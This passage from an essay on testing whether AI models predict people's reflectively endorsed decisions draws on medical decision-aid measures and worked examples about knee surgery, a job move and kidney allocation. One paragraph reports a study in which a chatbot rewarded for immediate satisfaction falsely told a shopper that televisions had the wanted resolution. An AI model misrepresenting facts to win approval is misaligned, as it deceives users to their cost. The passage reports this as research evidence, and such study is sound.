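The 500 people who passed are not a random half of the 1,000. They took the tests after reading the decision aid, and whatever helped them pass may also have affected whether they changed their minds. In the example, 24% of those who passed changed their answer, compared with 16% of those who failed. Understanding the facts may have led more people to change. Or people who enjoy thinking about medical decisions may both learn more and reconsider more often, in which case the aid did not cause the difference.

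Selecting people for concordance is worse, because researchers calculate concordance from the final answer, which is also what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a model identifies everyone's values correctly and always predicts the answer that fits them. Everyone who passes the concordance test has, by definition, given that answer, so the model would be right about all of them, even if half of the people in the study had ignored their values when they chose.

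Researchers should therefore treat accuracy for all 1,000 people as the main result, and publish a table like the one above so that readers can see how much that accuracy depends on people who failed a test. They can also group people by characteristics recorded before anyone read the decision aid, such as education, because the information cannot have affected those groupings.

To measure the effect of information, researchers have to compare the whole informed group with the whole uninformed group. Comparing only the people in each group who passed the knowledge test would bring the bias back, because those who pass without a decision aid mostly knew the facts already, while many of those who pass with one have just learned them.

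### Agreeing on the relevant facts

The medical measures are only a partly tested template for studies that check predictions of reflective endorsement, because researchers have done relatively little to test the measures of concordance, which come closest to it. The template also works only if people can agree on the relevant facts, researchers can measure values separately from the choice, the choice is bounded and the person's own, and researchers can observe whether the person later approves of it.

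These premises are easier to meet for some questions than others. The knee patient's choice is one example. Another is whether Carla, a teacher, should accept a better-paid job in a city 300 kilometres away. A third is the moral question of whether someone who drank heavily before falling ill should have lower priority for a donor kidney. This question is based on Keswani and colleagues' study, in which the imagined patients differed in how much they used to drink.

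For knee surgery, researchers can look up the rate of complications and ask patients and doctors which facts matter. The usual objection is that the experts' values affect which facts they include, as with overdiagnosis in breast screening. Researchers can test whether this matters by scoring the model with and without the disputed questions. If the scores are similar, the dispute does not affect the result.

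Carla can check the salary and the rent. Nobody knows whether she will make friends in the new city or how long her mother will stay healthy, and she may care more about those things. Researchers also could not write one knowledge test for 1,000 people with 1,000 different job offers. They could instead ask each person in advance what she would want to know, find whatever answers exist, and test her on those. The test would then reflect what each person thinks is relevant, but she may not think to ask about a fact that would have changed her mind.

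Knowledge tests are easier to standardise for some decisions outside medical treatment. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) applies values concordance to decisions about sharing medical data. The organisation that wants the data can state who will see it and why, so a knowledge test could be short and the same for everyone.

On the kidney question, researchers can establish how well transplants work in people who used to drink heavily. But someone who thinks past behaviour should never count will regard many facts about drinking as irrelevant, while someone who thinks it should count may want to know how much control drinkers have over their drinking. Choosing which facts to present is therefore part of the moral argument. Kanwal and Tran apply their requirement about accurate beliefs only to factual errors, not to moral disagreement. That limit is sensible, but it does not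 determine what people should read before they answer.

Deliberative polls offer a good reply. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them carefully vetted and balanced materials, let them question experts who disagree with each other, and survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people can accept this process as legitimate without agreeing on which way opinions should move. For the kidney question, supporters and opponents of lower priority could each approve the summary of their own case, and participants could identify both sides' main arguments in the knowledge test. The study would then measure what people endorse after that process. Another fair process, with different arguments or a different length, might lead some of them to another answer.

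### Measuring values apart from the choice

The knee patient can rate pain relief without mentioning surgery, although the items whose ratings best predict treatment often come close to naming it. Zilberstein and colleagues show one way to keep what people rate more separate from the treatment. They asked people what results a heart transplant system should achieve, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list or a fairer distribution of hearts, whereas earlier researchers had often asked which patient should get an organ. Their method needed about 40 comparisons per person. Knee patients could likewise compare "little pain after a long recovery" with "moderate pain and no recovery", without seeing the name of a treatment.

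This makes the questions about values less like the question about the choice. It doesn't prove that the resulting weights capture what someone cares about, because there is still no independent record to check them against. But if the weights help predict a choice the person makes later, when it is described differently, they are at least more than a restatement of that choice.

If every job Carla has liked was at a small school and also gave her freedom over her lessons, her past choices are a poor guide to which of the two she values. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on imaginary users with similar histories. Each user's preferred options always combined the same moral or social value with the same superficial feature, such as formal language. The researchers then put the value in one option and the feature in the other, and asked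 the models which the user would choose. The models picked the option with the value only 30% of the time.

The history fitted both explanations equally well, so that result does not show that the models were wrong 70% of the time. Carla may really like small schools. But the result is a good reason to ask her about her values instead of letting a model infer them from her choices. People also seem able to tell deeper values from superficial preferences when given definitions. In the human checks that Ashkinaze and colleagues ran, 70% of participants' non-neutral ratings separated the two correctly.

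For the kidney question, a person's values may be almost the same as her answer. If she says that people should bear the consequences of their own decisions, she has almost said that heavy drinkers should have lower priority. One reply is that people separate values from answers when they judge advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants reading advice about dilemmas favoured an AI advisor that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values seemed to support.

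This supports the idea that values and decisions are distinct, but it also makes scoring harder, because researchers cannot count either decision as a mismatch if the same values can support both. A person who reflects on a moral question may also revise her principle to fit a particular case. The philosopher John Rawls called this movement back and forth between principles and judgements the search for a "reflective equilibrium". Someone who believes in personal responsibility but cannot bring herself to send a former drinker to the back of the queue may not have finished reflecting. For moral questions, researchers would do better to respond to a mismatch by asking her more than by excluding her from the results.

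### Whether the choice is bounded and the person's own

The knee patient is choosing from a short list of treatments. Her choice will affect her husband, and her surgeon can refuse to operate, but people generally accept that she has the final say over her own treatment. A researcher can write down the options, set a date and later find out what she did.

Carla's options are open-ended. She could accept, decline, ask to start a year later, commute for part of the week or use the offer to get a raise from her present school. If she has a partner and children, the decision is partly theirs. Researchers can make the question manageable by narrowing it, for example to whether she will accept this offer by the end of the month. Decision aids do much the same when they list "wait and see" as an option. For a family decision, researchers could record each adult's answer and have the model predict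 both.

This would limit the study to testing the model on the narrow question. A model might correctly predict that Carla will decline the offer but fail to predict that, after thinking about it, she would want to leave teaching. An AI system that advises people about their lives would have to answer the broad question much more often.

Answering the kidney question does not change any patient's place in the queue, so researchers have no uptake to record and cannot apply that part of the informed choice measure. Defenders of the template can fairly reply that researchers can leave uptake out because reflective endorsement does not require action. Researchers would still have the person's knowledge, reasons and considered answer.

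But behaviour was also useful, because actions have consequences for the person who takes them. A patient who agrees to surgery has a strong reason to think it over, while someone who answers a survey about imaginary patients can be careless without being affected. Researchers could record a real action, such as signing a petition or giving part of the study payment to a campaign, though whether she signed would also depend on how she feels about petitions in general. Even a perfect prediction of her answer would concern only her own view, and people on the waiting list have not agreed to let her judgement, or a model's forecast of it, decide their place.

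### Observing later approval

Researchers can ask the knee patient in six months whether she would make the same choice. Studies of decision regret have shown that her answer will depend partly on luck, and it will also depend on when they ask. *Nine Recommendations for Decision Aid Implementation from the Clinician Perspective* (2020), a study of decision aids for prostate cancer, warns that patients may judge a decision differently as its long-term consequences appear. Kanwal and Tran's definition also depends on when the person looks back. A model could be right about the knee patient at six months and wrong at ten years, so researchers have to set the follow-up date before they seal the prediction.

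Asking too early is also risky. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a chatbot to advise simulated shoppers. When they rewarded it for how satisfied the shoppers were at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' real benefit fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted. When the simulated shoppers instead gave feedback after learning what they had bought, satisfaction and real benefit both rose. This is good evidence that approval given after people learn the outcome can be a better standard than immediate approval, at least in a simulation where each purchase either meets the shopper's requirements or does not.

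Carla's move has no such list of requirements. If she goes, she will never see the life she would have had by staying. The move may also change what she values, so that after two years of new friends and city life she approves of a choice that her earlier self would have regretted. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about her values before and after the move. Which set of values counts matters less if she approves of the move by both. If she approves only by the later set, researchers cannot use the measures to decide which Carla's judgment the model should have predicted.

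The kidney question is easier than the other two in one respect. The answer has no consequences for the person who gives it, so her later answer does not depend on whether an operation succeeded or a new job went well. But it is hard to tell a considered change from a random one. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered or that they were tired of the task. Others seemed inconsistent.

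Asking the question several times over a few months would help. Someone who answers "yes, yes, no, no, no" has probably changed her mind, and the researchers can ask her why. If her answers are instead "yes, no, yes, no, yes", she probably hasn't settled on a view, so there is no endorsement yet for a model to predict.
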